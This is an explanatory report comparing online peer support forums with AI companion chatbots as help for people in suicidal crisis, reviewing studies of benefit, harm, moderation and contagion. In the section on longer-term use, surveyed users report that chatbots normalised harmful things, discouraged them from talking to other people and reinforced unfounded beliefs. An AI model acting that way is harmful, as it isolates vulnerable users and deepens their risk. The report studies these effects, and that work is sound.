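# Peer support forums as a model for how AI companion chatbots detect and respond to users in crisis

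## Peer support forums, AI companions and why they are compared

Peer support is help from people who have lived through a difficulty to others in the same position, given as equals and not as clinicians. Online, much of it happens on forums, where one user posts and others reply, a minute or a week later. People with suicidal thoughts have supported one another this way for decades. More recently, many people have also begun to write about their worst moments to AI chatbots, some sold as companions and others as general assistants.

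Forums and chatbots both receive written messages, at any hour, from people who may be in danger, and there may be no clinician to respond. Forums have dealt with this problem for longer and mostly in public, so researchers have been able to record what helped and what did harm. Chatbot developers have a much shorter record, and most of it is private.

Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, people can call Samaritans on 116 123.

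### Kinds of forum

In *Understanding the Impacts of Online Mental Health Peer Support Forums*, Marshall, Booth and colleagues (2024) explain how forums affect their users, drawing on 102 documents and 18 interviews with people who run or moderate forums in Britain. They define a moderator as any staff member or volunteer who oversees a forum. Moderators usually keep discussions going, enforce the rules, remove posts and answer users directly. Forums differ mainly in who does this work and how much of it gets done.

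Charities and health services host forums with formally trained moderators, some of whom are volunteers. On clinically moderated forums, the moderators are health professionals. Even with institutional backing, a forum can have too few users to stay active. One host said attempts to open forums inside small regional health services had failed for this reason.

Other forums are run by volunteers, often people who have had the same difficulties, and many are hosted on large platforms. *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces*, by Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, describes SuicideWatch, a support community on Reddit that opened in December 2008 and had more than 516,000 members in February 2025. It had eight active moderators. Its rules forbid trolling, promoting suicide, "tough love" and guilt-tripping, and advise against recommending particular therapies or medications. The researchers collected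 59,607 posts from May 2023 to February 2024, roughly 200 a day, excluding anything that users had deleted or moderators had removed. Half of the comments had 11 words or fewer, and 19.5% of the posts had no comments. Some people both sought and gave help. The totals imply that about 15,000 of the 36,879 people who posted also commented, though some of them may only have been answering replies to their own posts.

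Marshall and colleagues conclude that users of forums with little or no moderation are more likely to run into misinformation, hostility and accounts of very distressing circumstances. Strict moderation has drawbacks too. One host recalled working for communities that banned people as soon as they were in crisis, just when they had reached out.

People come to forums for themselves or because they are looking after someone else, and some read without posting. Many struggle to get help in person for reasons such as stigma, a shortage of services or distance. Others have friends and relatives who do not understand. Demand has grown. Reddit's depression forum went from 314,000 users at the end of 2017 to about a million in late 2023.

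### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots

A companion chatbot is an AI system built or used for a continuing personal relationship. Replika and Character.AI are designed as companion apps. A Replika user names a character and may talk with it for years, while Character.AI offers a large catalogue of characters, many written by other users. People also confide in general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, note that research has focused largely on dedicated companion apps and less on this everyday use of general-purpose chatbots.

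That emphasis doesn't seem to match how people use chatbots. For Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the polling firm YouGov surveyed American adults in May 2026. Among those who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI. The true gap is probably somewhat smaller, because YouGov found these people by asking about general-purpose chatbots and may have missed people who use only a companion app.

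Estimates of how common this is depend heavily on the survey question. Elon University puts the group at 27% of adult internet users, but its definition includes anyone who has chatted with AI for amusement, as two thirds of the group had. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) uses narrower categories and reports that, in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. The companionship figure is close to Elon University's, since a fifth of its group, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI for company when lonely.

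Younger people are much more likely to use chatbots for emotional support and companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) found that 20% of adults under 30 used them for emotional support and 7% for companionship, compared with 2% and 1% of those aged 65 and over. Reported use is even higher among adolescents. YouthLink Scotland's *Generation Isolation 2025* (2025) found that 39% of 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 in England had gone to a chatbot for advice, company or support, although only 6% trusted AI more than a real person.

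*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion. These users reported more loneliness than the other respondents. Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, whether AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both. However, about 93% of the whole sample had at least one strong in-person friendship, so at least three in four of the AI companion users must have had one too.

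Some people talk to chatbots about suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of active ChatGPT users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure and reports the accounts of 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. Thirty-six of them had used ChatGPT. Only four of the 53 described themselves as actively suicidal at the time. Most of the others had turned to AI after a quarrel or a loss, because an existing illness had worsened, or because life in general had become too much.

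### From a wish to a plan

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide. Shimgekar and colleagues cite estimates that between 9% and 12% of people worldwide have such thoughts at some point in their lives, and most of them never make an attempt. Ideation is passive when a person wishes to be dead but has no plan to bring it about, and active when the person has intent or a plan.

To find out where someone stands, clinicians and crisis workers often use Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*. The short screening version has six questions, the first five of them about the past month:

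1. Has the person wished to be dead, or to fall asleep and never wake?
2. Has the person had actual thoughts of suicide?
3. Has the person thought about how to do it?
4. Was there some intention of acting on the thoughts?
5. Has the person begun to work out the details, and did they mean to carry them out?
6. Has the person ever done anything, or prepared to do anything, to end their life, and was this in the past three months?

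Someone who answers no to the second question skips to the sixth. The screener sorts people into low, moderate and high risk, and anyone with intent, a plan or recent suicidal behaviour is rated high risk. Definitions differ on where active ideation begins. In the scale's own levels, as the medical reference site FPnotebook lists them, a general thought of killing oneself counts as active even without a method, intent or plan.

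The interpersonal theory of suicide, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner put forward in 2005, addresses why people think of suicide and why a minority of them act on it. In this theory, two feelings together produce the desire to die. Thwarted belongingness is the feeling of being alone and of having nobody who returns one's care. Perceived burdensomeness is the belief that one is a liability whose death would relieve others, and self-hatred usually goes with it. Acting on the desire also requires what Joiner called acquired capability, a reduced fear of death and a higher tolerance of pain that build up through experience. According to the theory, suicidal behaviour is most likely when all three are present.

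Compared with the interpersonal theory, the three-step theory gives more weight to psychological pain and hopelessness, and the integrated motivational-volitional model gives more weight to defeat and entrapment. Shimgekar and colleagues chose the interpersonal theory for their study of a forum because people work out whether they belong and whether they are a burden through what they say to one another.

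The same feature makes the theory useful for thinking about chatbots. A forum lets users belong to a group. Marshall and colleagues found that users also take satisfaction in knowing their posts have helped somebody, which gives them some evidence that they are not a burden. Users don't need to worry about imposing on a chatbot, because it cannot tire of them, but it doesn't need them either. One respondent to the Elon University survey said that giving to others is an important part of real relationships, and that AI gets no self-worth from how its users feel about it.

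### One message, two places

In an invented case, a woman of 24 writes at 2:10 a.m.: "Can't sleep again. Everyone would have an easier time without me and I don't think I can do another week of this." She clearly feels like a burden, but "another week" could refer to a job, to exhaustion or to a date she has in mind. A reader might guess at her answer to the first Columbia question, but would have to ask her the other five.

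Suppose she posts it on a moderated forum. The message appears under her username, or waits in a queue if moderators approve posts first. Other members who are awake can read it, including some who feel much as she does, and one of them may answer within minutes from their own experience. She may also get no answer until morning, because a forum can be open all night without a moderator awake. Marshall and colleagues found that users who get no reply feel ignored and more isolated, and one host believed that about half of people do not come back if they have heard nothing within 24 hours. Once a moderator reads the post, they can ask her directly whether she has a plan.

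If she types the same words to a companion, it answers in seconds, and no other user reads the exchange. The software may detect the crisis signal, meaning anything in her words or behaviour that suggests a risk of suicide or serious self-harm, and show her the number of a crisis line. It may also miss the signal and reply with sympathy about her bad week. Whether any employee of the company learns of the exchange depends on arrangements she probably knows nothing about.

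| | Moderated forum | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the message | Other members, silent readers and moderators | Normally no one but the user; company staff if a system flags the conversation and someone reviews it |
| Who can answer | Any member or moderator, though perhaps nobody does | The chatbot, at once |
| Who can intervene | Members can report the post; moderators can write to her privately, hide the post, point her to a crisis line and, on some forums, contact emergency services | The chatbot can point her to a crisis line; a human being can step in only if the company has arranged for it |
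| What record remains | A thread that others can read, and any notes the moderators keep | A transcript in her own chat history and on the company's systems |

### What the two share and where they part

People give similar reasons for using peer support forums and AI companions. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 32% had no professional or peer within reach during the crisis, 33% feared being judged and 26% did not want to burden anyone. The survey included only people who had used AI in a crisis, so these percentages cannot be generalised to everyone in crisis. But Huang and colleagues found the same attractions in what Reddit users write about chatbots: constant availability, anonymity, no judgement and no obligation to the listener. Constant availability matters because suicide attempts peak between midnight and three in the morning, when friends are asleep and clinics are shut.

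Forum users would recognise most of this. A moderator told Marshall and colleagues about a woman who disclosed domestic abuse on a forum after seeing a midwife, a family doctor and a health visitor in person without telling any of them. The moderator thought she could disclose it there because nobody knew who she was.

Anonymity works differently on forums and chatbots. Forum users post publicly without giving their names, while chatbot users write privately but often have an account that identifies them to the company. Elon University found that only 31% of the group it studied had much trust in the privacy of their chats, but 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people. Anonymity also emboldens bullies on forums, a problem people do not face when alone with a chatbot.

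The larger difference is that other people can correct a dangerous answer on a moderated forum. Another member can contradict it, a moderator can remove it, and the person who asked may have several other replies to weigh against it. When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the person in crisis is the only one in a position to notice.

Some users find that appealing. One respondent to the Elon University survey described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action". Another, who has bipolar disorder, told a chatbot about thoughts of suicide but kept them from a therapist for fear of forced hospital treatment. One forum user told researchers that they never posted such thoughts because the posts might be too much for other readers. Users of an AI companion don't have that worry because no other users read what they write. Some users will therefore probably say less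 if a company adds human oversight to its chatbot.

Privacy also makes chatbot use harder to study than social media, as Newsday noted in its coverage of the Elon University survey. Researchers can read thousands of forum threads and see who answered whom, and how. For chatbots, they mostly have to rely on what users remember, what companies choose to publish, and test messages they write themselves.

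## Whether moderated forums and companions help people at risk

There is little good evidence on whether forums or companions reduce suicidal thoughts, although many people say that one helped them through a bad period. Many of the studies have no comparison group, and the trials have mostly measured depression or loneliness rather than suicidal thoughts. Forum research has gone somewhat further than companion research, because a few teams have studied people who were already suicidal when they joined.

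### Affinity, a forum for young people in treatment

*An Enhanced Social Networking Intervention for Young People with Active Suicidal Ideation* (Bailey, Alvarez-Jimenez and colleagues, 2020) tested a private social network called Affinity. The 20 participants were patients aged 16 to 25 at a Melbourne clinic that treats complex depression, and all had had suicidal thoughts in the previous four weeks. Eleven had attempted suicide at some point, and 12 had planned or attempted it within the past six months. To join, they had to be attending the clinic regularly, be willing to use crisis services and name at least two emergency contacts.

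Affinity had a newsfeed, a forum where members worked through one another's problems, and 58 short comics that taught skills such as mindfulness. The researchers switched off private messaging so moderators could see everything members wrote to each other. Former patients who had trained as peer support workers ran the discussions. Two clinicians from the clinic each spent about a day a week monitoring how participants were doing.

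Research staff read all new posts twice a day on weekdays and once a day at weekends. Software blocked any post with words that might indicate suicide risk and texted a team member. If a post caused concern, someone phoned the participant to assess the risk and, if there was no answer, tried the two emergency contacts in turn. If nobody answered and the concern was serious, the protocol was to call emergency services. The participant's clinician heard about every such case. Staff checked the alert phone only in business hours, which left gaps at night. The terms of use told members that moderators could not respond in an emergency.

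After eight weeks, average suicidal ideation fell from 91.5 to 75.5 on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 150. That was still far above 31, the score that warrants further evaluation. Of the 17 people with scores from both dates, seven improved by more than measurement error would explain and two got worse. Thwarted belongingness and perceived burdensomeness, the two feelings from the interpersonal theory, also fell.

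Two participants attempted suicide during the study and needed hospital treatment. The study's psychiatrist judged that neither attempt was related to Affinity. Bailey and colleagues add that one of the two had used the site more than average and the other less. Some attempts were likely in a group with this history, and a study with 20 participants and two attempts is far too small to show whether Affinity made attempts more or less likely.

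The study also can't show that Affinity caused the improvement. It had no control group, everyone was receiving treatment, and people had joined soon after a period of suicidal thoughts, when some recovery was likely anyway. If the site did help, much of the benefit may have come from the comics, since participants who completed more of them had larger falls in depression and perceived burdensomeness.

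Members also had almost no opportunity to talk about suicide. The researchers had told them that the system would probably block such posts, and nobody raised the subject in the newsfeed. Affinity therefore provides some reassurance that suicidal young people can take part in a small, closely watched network, but very little evidence about what happens when they discuss their suicidal thoughts with one another.

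### Forums that people choose for themselves

Those discussions did take place on a forum attached to a Dutch suicide prevention platform. In 2017 it had 330 members, of whom 130 had posted at least once. Of 106 visitors who answered a survey, 78% had severe suicidal ideation. The survey asked the 49 respondents who had visited more than once how they felt straight after using the forum. Twenty-six (53%) felt no different, 17 (35%) felt better and six (12%) felt worse.

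Visitors valued the peer support and the anonymity, but they had hoped for more replies. Some had come looking for suicide methods (12%) or for someone to die with (3%). The researchers concluded that the forum reached few people, brought them few benefits and could harm them.

*Lived experience peer support programs for suicide prevention*, a review, describes an earlier survey of people who used suicide message boards, which had similar results. In that survey, 31% of respondents said taking part had made their suicidal thoughts less intense. Although 22% felt more motivated to seek professional help, the boards did not lead to more help-seeking elsewhere.

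Other evidence points towards harm. *The Impact of Suicidality-Related Internet Use* (Sueki, Yonemoto and colleagues, 2014) followed 5,495 Japanese internet users aged 20 to 49. About half had told an anonymous person online that they wished to die by suicide, consulted one about their mental health, or looked up suicide methods. The team measured suicidal ideation twice, six weeks apart, on a scale from 0 to 26. The 331 people who had disclosed a suicidal wish in the month before the study ended up 0.55 points higher than expected from their starting scores and circumstances (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.88). Consulting an anonymous person about mental health had no such association.

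Sueki and colleagues describe this as an increase in suicidal ideation, which is a little misleading. The average score among everyone who had used the internet in these ways fell from 8.5 to 8.0, while non-users stayed at 2.4. The "increase" is relative to the statistical model's prediction for similar people who had not done the same things online.

The comparison itself may have produced part of that difference. A non-user who scored 8 was far above the average for non-users and was probably having an unusually bad week, so the score would tend to drop back. A user who scored 8 was close to the average for users, so the score was less likely to drop. Users would then seem to do worse than non-users with the same starting score, even if their online activity had no effect. The researchers also did not know which sites people had used, so the results combine moderated forums, unmoderated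 boards and all other sites.

Self-selection could produce either the Dutch result or the Japanese one. The woman who wrote at 2:10 a.m. that everyone would have an easier time without her may have posted on the worst night of her month. She would then probably feel better a few weeks later whether or not anyone replied, and the forum would appear to have helped. But if she posted because she had been getting steadily worse, she might keep getting worse, and the forum would appear to have harmed her. Adjusting for her score on one date doesn't solve this, because a single score doesn't show whether she was getting better or worse.

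People also choose whether to keep using a forum. More than half of the Dutch respondents had visited only once, and the figures on feeling better or worse exclude them. Some may have got what they needed, while others may have found the forum useless or upsetting.

### How forums might help

Marshall and colleagues conducted a realist synthesis, a type of review that examines how a programme works, for whom and in what circumstances, rather than estimating its average effect. They proposed 22 explanations, each linking a feature of a forum to users' reactions and then to a result. In *Impacts of Using Peer Online Forums in Mental Health*, the Lancaster University team then tested the explanations about self-efficacy and social connection. They surveyed 791 users of seven British forums, interviewed 52 people and read 240 posts.

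Self-efficacy here means people's confidence that they can manage their own mental health. Users pick up practical ideas from the forum and are more inclined to try them when the advice comes from someone who has had the same problem. One interviewee described collecting skills from the forums like a little kit to take everywhere. People who had posted reported more self-efficacy than people who had only read, but more confident users may have been more willing to post in the first place.

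Users begin to feel connected to a forum by reading it. When they see members accept someone with experiences like their own, they start to feel that they would be accepted too. The effect is stronger if they post and get a prompt, sympathetic answer. In the survey, 58% said the forum had made them feel less alone and 47% said less isolated, while about a fifth said it had not.

Helping others also seems to matter. Even on their first visit, 41% had come partly to help someone else. One interviewee said that being able to help meant "there's still a point in me being here", which is close to the opposite of perceived burdensomeness.

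The same processes can also harm users. Some felt responsible for other people's welfare, and some relived their own traumas when they read about similar ones. After moderators removed one young person's posts about sexuality and identity, that person concluded that these were not things to talk about in person either.

The symptom scores showed much less benefit than the interviews did. Average anxiety fell by about a third of a point every six weeks on a 21-point scale, and depression did not change significantly. The study had no control group, and only 326 of the 791 people completed the third survey, at 12 weeks. The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-8, a version of a standard questionnaire that leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts. Three quarters of the participants had symptoms serious enough to count as clinical cases, but the results don't show whether any became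 less suicidal.

If these explanations are right, a companion should provide part of what a forum does. It can suggest ways of coping and respond kindly to a disclosure. But it has no experience of its own to make its advice credible, and it does not need the user's help. Companions would therefore probably bring some relief but do less about loneliness and the feeling of being useless to others.

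### Randomised trials of forums

Random assignment avoids self-selection because chance decides who gets the forum. *The Effectiveness of an Online Support Group for Members of the Community* (Griffiths, Mackinnon and colleagues, 2012) reports a randomised trial with 311 distressed Australian adults. The researchers assigned people to a moderated depression forum, an online self-help course, both together, or a control website with general health information. Each programme lasted 12 weeks.

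The forum had produced no significant benefit over the control website at the end of the 12 weeks, but a difference appeared later. The share of the forum group with clinically significant depression fell from 87% at the start to 67% after the programme, 55% at six months and 46% at a year. In the control group, it fell from 79% to 73%, 71% and 65% at the same points.

An effect that appears so late is hard to interpret. Half of the forum group posted 13 times or fewer during the programme, and only a quarter posted at all in the three months after it. The researchers suggest that people may have used communication skills from the forum in their offline lives, or sought professional help. Dropout is another possible explanation. By 12 months, 41 of the 80 people in the forum group were no longer providing usable answers, compared with 26 of 77 in the control group. If those who had gained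 least were the most likely to leave, the forum would look more effective than it was.

The forum's rules banned discussion of suicide or self-harm, and the published results cover only depression. The trial also excluded anyone seeing a mental health professional, so its participants were very different from the patients who used Affinity.

Trials with young people have had mixed results too. The systematic review *Online Peer-to-Peer Support for Young People With Mental Health Problems* describes one trial in which a moderated forum reduced anxiety but had no significant effect on depression. In another, people given a message board and online information did no better than people given only the information. *Exploring cross-cultural effectiveness of internet-based depression treatment (IBAT-D) with peer-to-peer support* describes a planned trial that will compare an online depression programme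 with and without a moderated forum, in groups of 80.

### What happened when people tried companions

The best-known claim that companion chatbots prevent suicide comes from a survey of Replika users in late 2021. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used the app for more than a month. Thirty of them, or 3%, said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that Replika had "almost certainly" been solely responsible for preventing an attempt at least once.

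There is no reason to dismiss these accounts, and the true number may be higher, since the students were not asked directly. But the sample excluded anyone who had stopped using Replika within a month, including people it had failed or upset. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many similar students would have found another reason to stay alive. Also, according to the paper's abstract, Replika halted suicidal ideation in these students, which is different from preventing an attempt.

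Replika has also changed since 2021, when it combined a language model with dialogues written by clinical psychologists. That version immediately referred users to crisis services if they typed certain words about suicide, depression or abuse. The survey is best read as a record of how some people felt that version had helped them.

More recent trials have been less encouraging. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on an experiment there with 296 first-semester students. For two weeks, each student either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI "friend" that researchers designed to be as supportive as possible, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The texters' loneliness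 fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

This result fits the Lancaster interviews. The other student was also new to the university and could need something in return. However, the effect was small, the period was short, and the pairs texted privately, without a forum or moderator.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises another trial, in which 183 people spent three weeks either chatting daily with a companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall benefit for loneliness, social health or human relationships, and did no measurable harm to them. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

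The evidence on older adults is too sparse to draw conclusions. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials with 190 participants and finds no significant effect on loneliness. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm. The review also covers assistive robots as well as chatbots.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reviews both companions and chatbots designed to deliver therapy. It presents the evidence that therapeutic chatbots reduce symptoms in the short term as stronger than the evidence for companions. It also treats that evidence as specific to structured programmes, so the evidence does not show that a general companion has the same benefits.

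### Longer-term use of companions

A trial of two or three weeks cannot show the possible effects of using a companion for years. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI between September 2024 and September 2025, and 439 of them again about a year after their first answers. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being later. However, heavy users tended to remain so, and those using it heavily at the second survey had somewhat lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for much of the link between heavy use and lower well-being.

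The effects were very small. The researchers measured companion use, time with other people and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so they can't tell which came first. Talking to characters might have led users to see less of their friends, or users might have turned to characters because they had fewer friends to see.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected everything they had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika community. It compared them with matched users who wrote about general-purpose chatbots, wrote about voice assistants, or did not write about AI assistants. After the first Replika post, users' language showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal ideation than the comparison would predict.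 They also wrote more about grief and about other people.

Matching makes this stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it can only account for what people had revealed on Reddit. Someone may install Replika because of a bereavement or break-up they never mentioned there, and that event would then explain both the installation and the darker posts. Joining a Replika community also gives people a new place to write about loneliness, so they may mention it more often without feeling lonelier. The study's interviews are more mixed. Some of the 18 users valued the emotional support and the chance to practise social situations, while others described relying on the companion too much and withdrawing from people.

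*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Three quarters of all respondents said they found the conversations helpful often or very often, and people with and without suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits.

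The people with suicidal thoughts reported greater drawbacks, including more reliance on the AI. They were also more likely to say that a chatbot had normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. Two thirds of those with active ideation had experienced at least one of these, compared with 44% of those without it. Since this was a single survey, it can't show whether the chatbots made people worse or people who were already worse had different conversations. Even so, a high average satisfaction score is poor evidence of safety, because it can hide differences like these.

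The survey also asked about staying safe from urges to attempt suicide or self-harm. Of the 107 people who considered this very or extremely important, 61% said AI helped them with it often or almost every time. People whose chatbot had helped them organise their thoughts were more likely to say they had delayed acting on such urges. Delaying action is a more specific benefit than feeling less lonely, and it would be worth testing in a trial.

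### Who took part and what researchers measured

| Study | Who could take part | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Young people with recent suicidal ideation who were in treatment; no upper limit on risk | Suicidal ideation, depression, belonging and burdensomeness |
| Dutch forum survey | Visitors to a suicide prevention forum | Feelings straight after a visit |
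| Sueki and colleagues | Internet users aged 20 to 49; the plan was to exclude anyone who had planned or attempted suicide in the past month | Suicidal ideation, hopelessness, distress and loneliness |
| *Impacts of Using Peer Online Forums in Mental Health* | Forum users aged 16 and over | Anxiety, depression and experiences of the forum |
| Griffiths and colleagues | Distressed adults, excluding those in professional treatment or with a history of psychosis or bipolar disorder | Depression |
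| Maples and colleagues | Adult students who had used Replika for over a month | Loneliness, social support and users' own accounts |
| UBC | First-semester university students | Loneliness |
| Zhang and colleagues | American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month | General well-being |
| Yuan and colleagues | Reddit users who had written about their Replika | Language in public posts, including signs of suicidal ideation |
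| Varadarajan and colleagues | American adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for support | Reported benefits and harms |

None of the trials of forums or companions described here randomised people because they were suicidal and then measured whether they became less so. Bailey and colleagues note that studies of online mental health programmes typically exclude people at high risk of suicide. Varadarajan and colleagues say that clinical trials of chatbots have tended to enrol people with mild to moderate symptoms and to test specialised systems. Of their own respondents, 16% used AI as their only form of support, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, so trials tend to leave out many of the people who have no other support.

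Studies can include at least some people at risk of suicide. Van Spijker, van Straten and Kerkhof (2014), in *Effectiveness of Online Self-Help for Suicidal Thoughts*, randomly assigned 236 adults with mild to moderate suicidal thoughts to an unguided online course or a waiting list. The course reduced suicidal thoughts slightly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the effect was larger among people who had attempted suicide more than once. Bailey and colleagues concluded from their Affinity study that future studies on their platform should not exclude people because they are at high risk.

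## How suicidal thinking and self-harm spread between users

Affinity's software blocked posts about suicide, and the Australian depression forum banned the subject. Rules like these partly reflect a fear of contagion, meaning a rise in suicidal thoughts or acts caused by exposure to other people's.

Researchers do not always use "contagion" to mean that one person's suicide influenced another's. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2014) reviewed 340 publications in *Suicide Contagion* and found that about a fifth used the word to mean a cluster, a group of suicides closer together in time and place than expected. Another 11% gave no clear definition. Cheng and colleagues object that calling every cluster contagious is circular, because it treats closeness as proof of influence. Several people might die by suicide in the same badly run institution without influencing one another.

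Clusters also account for few suicides. *A Pilot Case-Control Study of the Social Media Activity* gives an estimate of 3% for Australia as a whole and 6% for young people there. According to *Risk factors associated with suicide clusters in Australian youth*, young people are two to four times as likely as adults to be part of a cluster.

### From exposure to imitation

Imitation was the most common explanation in the publications that Cheng and colleagues reviewed, and they consider it the most useful one for research. In the 1960s the psychologist Wheeler described how it might work. Someone is already inclined to do something, but inner restraints hold them back. When they see another person do it without punishment, those restraints weaken. On this account, exposure makes it easier for someone who already has a suicidal wish to act on it, but does not create the wish.

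Suppose a man who has thought about suicide for months reads the post that the woman of 24 wrote at 2:10 a.m. It will probably affect him more if he identifies with her, perhaps because he is about her age and can't sleep either. *Developing a Suicide Prevention Social Media Campaign With Young People* lists earlier suicidal thoughts and a similar background among the factors that seem to make people more susceptible. Domaradzki (2021), in *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*, reviewed 108 papers on media coverage of suicide and found that people strongly tend to imitate others of their own nationality, age and gender.

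Over the next few weeks, the man reads many threads in which members agree that suicide is an understandable response to a life like his. Suicide begins to seem ordinary to him, which researchers call normalisation. The last step is imitation, which occurs if he starts to plan or do what he has read about. This sequence combines findings about separate steps, and most readers will never reach the last one.

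### Similar people in one place

Forum members would resemble one another even if none of them influenced the others. *A qualitative systematic review of experiences and perceptions of youth suicide* explains that people are drawn to others like themselves and that friends often face the same stresses. Friends' depression predicts an adolescent's own depression fairly well. The review therefore considers shared causes a reasonable alternative to the "copycat" explanation.

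Contagion is especially hard to identify in forums for suicidal people, where members join because they already have suicidal thoughts. If several members get worse in the same week, they may have influenced each other, or they may have got worse for other reasons. To tell the difference, researchers need to compare members who saw a particular kind of post with similar members who did not, and assess both groups before and afterwards.

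Both explanations can be true. Two friends may have been alike to begin with, and one's death may still leave the other feeling hopeless and alone. But according to the same review, there is no empirical basis for the common belief that discussing suicide makes it more frequent. A forum that bans the subject may therefore prevent useful conversations as well as harmful ones.

### The Werther and Papageno effects

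The best evidence of contagion comes from research on news coverage. A rise in suicides after harmful coverage of a suicide is called the Werther effect, after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. The novel's hero kills himself, and some readers reportedly did the same in the 1770s. In the 1970s, the sociologist David Phillips began comparing suicide rates before and after widely publicised deaths.

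*Position paper on symbiotic intelligence in healthcare* cites a meta-analysis of 31 studies in which suicides rose by about 13% after media reports of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. These figures cover whole populations, so they don't show that the people who died had seen the coverage. Still, the rise in deaths by the same method is hard to explain without imitation. A recession might increase suicides in general, but it would not lead people to choose the method just reported.

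Stories can also protect people. This is called the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who considers suicide because he thinks he has lost the woman he loves, until friends show him another way to cope. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* describes the first study of the effect, which found that fewer suicides followed news reports about people who had considered suicide and come through the crisis. *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality* cites a later meta-analysis, which found that such stories particularly benefited people vulnerable to suicidal thoughts.

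How a story presents suicide seems to matter a great deal. *Is the narrative the message?* builds on an earlier study of newspapers read in Toronto, which found more suicides after reports that presented suicide as inevitable. If forum posts work in the same way, a thread where someone explains how they got through a bad year should help readers, and one where everybody agrees that nothing can help should harm them. This is an inference from newspapers to forums, where a post has far fewer readers but they may know the person who wrote it.

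### What three reviews found about forums

*The Power of the Web* (Daine, Hawton and colleagues, 2013) found only 14 studies of the internet's influence on self-harm and suicide among people under 25. Several described forums as supportive communities where members congratulated one another for not self-harming and encouraged one another to see a doctor. In one analysis of 3,219 forum posts, 28% offered informal support, while 9% concerned the effects of self-harm or how to hide it. Members who shared self-harm techniques tended to view telling anyone more negatively.

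On some forums, members discussed self-harm so routinely that it might come to seem normal. One American study linked discussion forums, but not social networking sites, to increases in suicidal thinking. Daine and colleagues concluded that the research could not separate cause from effect.

Four years later, the evidence had grown to 46 studies. *A systematic review of the relationship between internet use, self-harm* (Marchant, Hawton and colleagues, 2017) classed 11 as showing a positive influence, 18 a negative one and 17 a mixture. Results were better for forums than for the internet as a whole. Of the 14 papers about forums, nine were positive, five were mixed and none was wholly negative.

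That result is weaker than it looks. Five of the nine positive papers described the same forum, which researchers had built for a study with 77 participants. The nine papers had 107 participants in total, not counting people whose posts the researchers had only read. One of the mixed papers was a survey of 164 users of suicide forums, who reported a substantial fall in suicidal thoughts after they began using the forums. This survey also could not show that the forums caused the fall.

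Marchant and colleagues also describe a probable suicide cluster among eight adolescents in New Zealand. The adolescents did not all attend the same school, but social networking sites, including memorial pages, connected them. News of the deaths spread quickly through these pages. The authorities found the cluster harder to recognise because the adolescents came from different places.

The most recent of the three reviews, *Effectiveness, acceptability and potential harms of peer support for self-harm* (Abou Seif, John-Baptiste Bastien and colleagues, 2022), is narrower, covering only peer support outside clinics and excluding unmoderated forums. It included ten studies, eight of them about online support, and none had a control group. In the studies where members were asked, between 41% and 50% said the group had led them to self-harm less. In one of these studies, 46% reported no change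 and 10% said they self-harmed more.

The risk that came up most often was triggering, when something a person reads or sees brings on an urge to self-harm. In one study, 12 of 74 forum users said they visited to be triggered. These users described feeling competitive when they read other people's posts, and some considered their own self-harm "inadequate".

Abou Seif and colleagues also report that some members had to post increasingly extreme content or images to prove they still needed help and keep receiving support. This would be particularly damaging because the group would be rewarding people for getting worse, even if every reply was kind. However, the review cites only one study for this, of young people on Reddit, Instagram and Twitter. The reviewers counted these platforms as moderated, but they are very different from a small forum where a moderator reads everything.

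The same thing could plausibly happen on a large support forum, where replies are scarce. About a fifth of the SuicideWatch posts described earlier had no comments. To test this, researchers would need to check whether more extreme posts get more replies, and whether their writers then go further. Smaller groups might reduce the pressure, since one study in the review suggested that their members were less likely to feel ignored.

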